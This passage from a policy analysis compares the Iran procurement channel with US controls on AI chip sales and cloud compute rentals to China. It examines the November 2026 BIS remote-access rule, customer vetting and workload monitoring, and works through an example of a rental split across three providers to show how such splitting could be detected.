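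Avellar and Grunewald suggest counting each customer's purchases over a year to decide which customers need a full investigation, with a computer system comparing sellers' reports with shipment records. This would stop the simplest version of this trick, in which one company uses several suppliers, but not ten companies with the same hidden owner, unless investigators discovered the link. The draft treaty applies its limit of 16 H100s to chips that are in one place or connected to each other, whoever bought them. That is closer to what governments care about, but they can enforce it only if they know where the chips are.

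### Why the precedent may mislead

The channel relied on many governments to recognise listed goods, but AI chips come from very few places. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes a type of machine needed to produce them. A government that monitors a few factories can count nearly all the chips as they are made, which nobody could do for carbon fibre or vacuum pumps. China's chip industry is the main exception, and it will matter more as it grows.

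The United States can also refuse a sale or change its rules without the agreement of the Security Council or a committee of rivals. Companies everywhere that want more American chips have reason to comply. Much of the channel's experience of slow compromise therefore doesn't apply to the United States.

Chips could also report their location, whereas the governments that approved sales to Iran had to send someone to look. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the Japanese machine tools that stop working when moved had been on the market for almost a decade when the negotiators reached the nuclear deal. The channel's rules did not require such technology. Whether location checks will work better for chips depends on the regulations that follow the Chip Security Act, if it passes, and on how well the secret keys withstand attack.

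The most important difference is that China has not agreed to the American controls, whereas Iran accepted the channel in return for relief from sanctions. When Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese company that evades the controls breaks American law but may have its own government's sympathy. The old UN ban on sales to Iran, which Iran never accepted, is therefore a better parallel to the chip controls than the channel that replaced it.

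These objections are strongest at the factory and at the Chinese border. They are weaker in the countries in between, where a smuggled chip passes through resellers, freight companies and data-centre operators. Although Nvidia may be the only designer of a chip, once a small reseller in a third country owns it, the United States has the same trouble following it that Finland would have had following a frequency converter through Pakistan and Dubai. The American government also needs the host country's help to enter a building or arrest a smuggler. Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states want American chips and also trade with China. Like the governments that sold to Iran through the channel, they have commercial reasons not to scrutinize sales too closely.

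## Vetting rentals of cloud computing

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one in another country. It sends its data and software over the internet to a cloud provider, which runs the software on its chips. No chips cross a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The company then downloads the finished AI model as a file. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry that in under half an hour.

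A customer can rent a few chips within minutes. Renting thousands takes longer, because providers rarely have that many idle and usually want a contract first, so a government could review a large rental before it began, as it reviews a sale. The use of the chips is harder to review, because a customer can run a shopping site's recommendations one day and train a language model the next, on the same chips and under the same contract. But the provider keeps the chips and can cut off access at any time.

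### Would the Iranian rules have covered a rental?

Resolution 2231 required approval for listed goods and for technical help, finance and other services connected with them. Suppose a German firm had kept a listed machine tool in Stuttgart and let an Iranian company send it designs over the internet. Operating it for the company would have been a service connected with the machine's use, and the resolution covered goods supplied for Iran's benefit as well as goods shipped there. A cautious official would probably have asked for approval.

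A less cautious one could have replied that the rules on services accompanied a rule about supplying goods, and that the firm had supplied no goods. The question did not come up in any of the first 16 proposals, the only ones publicly described in detail.

The United States had interpreted its own export law narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and repeated this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the use of chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China. A phrase like "other services" is a poor basis for controlling rentals, since officials can reasonably read it as covering them or not.

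### Earlier attempts to identify customers

The United States first tried to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft such a requirement because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

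Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to make foreign resellers do the same. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order on identification in place.

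In any case, the proposal applied only to American cloud companies and their resellers, so a customer could avoid identifying itself by renting from an unrelated foreign provider, even one using the same American chips.

Later measures concentrated on China. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to close the rental loophole, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review some chip sales to China. Introl lists strict "know your customer" requirements among the conditions, so a duty to identify customers had returned, but it applied to chip sales.

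### The rule of November 2026

BIS extended its controls to many rentals on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect immediately, with public comments to follow. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Iran. BIS decides each application on its merits.

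The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales.

The rule regulates the chips and leaves the computing largely outside export law. It can do this because American law counts a change of use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", so a chip can need a new licence without moving. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for Norwegian customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that someone who bought the chips second-hand has the same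 duty. The rule therefore covers foreign cloud companies that the 2024 proposal would have missed.

Computing power counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

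The score measures speed, so the length of the rental does not affect it. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one who rents 1,000 for a week exceeds it. The first customer gets about 36 times as much computing.

Chips count together if they are in one data centre or in "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. It is less clear whether different customers' use is added together. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their combined use exceeds the threshold, but none reaches it alone. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for "companies", Wiley for "an entity", and the rule's introduction uses both terms. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the point.

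Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This duty is wider than the licence requirement. A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder must disclose that shareholder, but the shareholding alone does not require its provider to get a licence. A Chinese company that really moved its headquarters to Singapore might also fall outside the licence requirement.

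The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS does not think they pose the same threat. A Chinese retailer can rent thousands of chips for recommendations without triggering the rule, but its provider has to know that the retailer is using the chips for nothing else.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

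Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. As recently as May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) advised that genuine operators who otherwise followed the export rules did not have to stop ongoing use. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the old advice when it signed a five-year contract in 2025 has some reason to complain.

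### Expected effects on Chinese laboratories

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December. The rule was then 16 days old, so some of those deals may have been waiting for a licence. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train more of their models at home and use data centres abroad for inference (running finished models for users).

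The threshold gives them a reason to divide the work that way. Training usually needs many chips with fast connections between them, but copies of a finished model can answer questions independently, so a laboratory could spread them over small, unconnected data centres. A cloud company that balanced requests among its sites would probably be running linked data centres, but several separate companies might not be.

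SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s. If the true figure is even half that, Chinese laboratories can fall back on a good deal of computing at home, and the new rule will make smuggled chips more valuable.

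### Checking who the customer is

A provider can ask for a company's registration papers, the names of its owners and directors, and its bank details. Company registers are often a weak source, because some do not list the real owners and a nominee may hold the shares for someone else.

Payments are harder to disguise. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 700 chips costs about $1 million a month. A new company with four employees and no sales must be getting that money from someone else, and its bank may know who. The money could still pass through several countries, or come from an investor with an innocent reason for staying private.

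These checks collect passports and home addresses from people who have done nothing wrong, and a hacker could steal these records from the provider. The checks also produce customer lists that competitors would like to see. Both problems are manageable if the provider keeps the documents and gives the government only the owner's identity and the result of the check, but officials then have to trust the provider's work.

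### Adding up a customer's computing

No cloud provider can see how much computing its customer rents from other providers. To add up a customer's rentals, a government would need every provider to report the customer's ultimate owner, the type and number of chips, and the rental dates.

Reselling would make the totals unreliable. If one company rents 700 chips to a second, which rents them to a third, and the first two both report their rentals, adding the reports together could give a total of 1,400 chips. Reports would have to identify the data centre and the final user, but resellers may not want to reveal their customers to their own suppliers.

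The totals are also commercially sensitive. If a laboratory suddenly triples its rentals, a rival can guess that it is training a new model. Some of the largest cloud companies develop AI models themselves, so they would benefit from seeing each other's reports. Members of the Procurement Working Group promised not to exploit exporters' information commercially, but a safer system would send the reports to a government office and never show them to other providers.

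### Telling one workload from another

Cloud providers can learn something about a job without reading the customer's data, by measuring power use, how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. A large training run tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic among them, while the load from serving a finished model rises and falls with the time of day as people use it.

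The patterns overlap, however. Developers now often train a model on answers that it generates, so one job can involve both training a model and running it. Recommender systems also need training, and some newer ones use the same kind of neural network as language models, which makes the exception in the American rule hard to police from measurements alone. A customer could also disguise a job by adding pointless calculations, though it would have to pay for them.

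Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose providers host 10,000 large rentals, of which 50 are secretly training runs that need a licence, and a test correctly classifies 95% of those 50 and 95% of the rest. It would catch 47 or 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag almost 500 others. Fewer than one in ten flagged rentals would be unlicensed training runs, so a flag could justify questioning the customer but not an automatic penalty.

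Reading the customer's software and data would settle more cases, but it would expose far more confidential information. A hospital's computing job may contain patient records, and an AI company's code may be its most valuable property. Some chips can also keep a job encrypted while they run it, which protects honest customers from their provider but prevents such inspection.

### One job, three providers

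Suppose an AI company in Shenzhen wants 2,100 H100s for 90 days to train a model. At one data centre, that would be about 33 million units of processing performance, almost three times the American threshold. Instead, the company's subsidiaries in Singapore, Dubai and Dublin each rent 700 chips from a different provider, one in Japan, one in Norway and one in Canada. That comes to about 11 million units per provider, just under the threshold.

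Nobody has to lie. If the Norwegian provider discovers the Chinese parent, it still sees a rental too small to need a licence.

Distance makes the job slower, because chips in a training run normally combine their results after every step. Researchers have developed methods that let separate groups of chips work for hundreds of steps before combining results. The company could also avoid the problem by generating training data in Japan, training the model in Norway and refining it in Canada, with each site sending its files to the next.

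BIS could argue that a single training run across the three sites makes them "linked". That argument is weaker if each site handles a separate stage. In either case, someone would first have to notice that the sites were connected.

| Record | What one provider sees | What the three records show together |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and dates | 700 chips for 90 days | 2,100 chips over the same 90 days |
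| Ultimate owner | A Chinese parent, below the threshold | The same parent three times |
| Payments | Invoices paid on time | Money from the same account or group of companies |
| Network traffic | Large transfers to an outside address | The addresses belong to the other two providers |
| Chip activity | Regular pauses | Pauses at the same moments, or one site starting when another finishes |

The first two records are enough to find the three contracts. They don't prove that the contracts serve one job, since large companies often use several providers to get a better price or to guard against outages. The last two could show that the sites are working together, but they reveal much more about the customer's business. A government could therefore pool records of owners, chip counts and dates for every large rental, and ask for network and activity logs only when the combined total passed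 the threshold.

If the parent had used nominees to hide its ownership, a search by owner would have found nothing. Payment records might still have connected the three subsidiaries, but only if the pool had included those records from the start, which would have meant collecting financial details about every large customer.

The reporting threshold would also have to be well below 700 chips. If providers reported only rentals large enough to need a licence, they would report none of these three. With a threshold of 100 chips, they would report all three, and the company would need more than 20 providers to avoid being reported.

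The Iranian channel had the advantage of sending all proposals to the same reviewers, so a buyer who split an order for listed goods among three exporting countries would have left three applications with the same group. Cloud providers, by contrast, report to different governments or to none. BIS can pressure foreign providers because they want American chips, but Japanese, Norwegian and Canadian privacy laws may limit what the providers can hand over.

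### Continuing use and the power to cut it off

Iranian end-use certificates were most credible for machines that were hard to move or adapt. A similar promise would be much weaker evidence for a rental, because a statement that was true when made can become false within months without anyone touching the chips. The American rule therefore requires a licence when the use changes. A provider could also ask for a new statement every month, which would make lies easier to punish but no easier to detect.

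Cloud providers already have evidence that exporters to Iran could get only by sending someone to look. Their systems record every day how many chips a customer uses and where the data goes. Like those exporters, though, providers have a weak motive to check carefully, because they earn money from the customers they are checking.

Providers can also cut off a customer within minutes, whereas an exporter to Iran could not take back a machine it had delivered. A member of the Procurement Working Group with doubts had good reason to refuse, since a mistake was almost impossible to undo. A reviewer with doubts about a cloud customer could instead allow 300 chips for a month, check the records and then decide about the rest. Penalties could also be gradual, from a smaller allowance to a short suspension.

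Cutting off a customer's access achieves less the later it happens. If officials in the Shenzhen example matched the three contracts on day 30 and then took 50 days to decide, the average in the Iranian channel, they would finish on day 80 of a 90-day job. Cutting off access after day 90 would not recover the model. Officials would need the power to suspend customers before investigating them, and some of those customers would be innocent.

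A customer whose training run was wrongly suspended would lose time but little finished work, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints. A suspension would do more harm to a hospital or bank that was running a finished model for its patients or customers.

But checkpoints also help a dishonest customer. A company that has downloaded its latest checkpoint can resume the job with another provider, so cutting it off achieves little unless other providers hear about it. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group solved a similar problem by telling one another which sales they had refused. Cloud companies would need a comparable system that works within hours.
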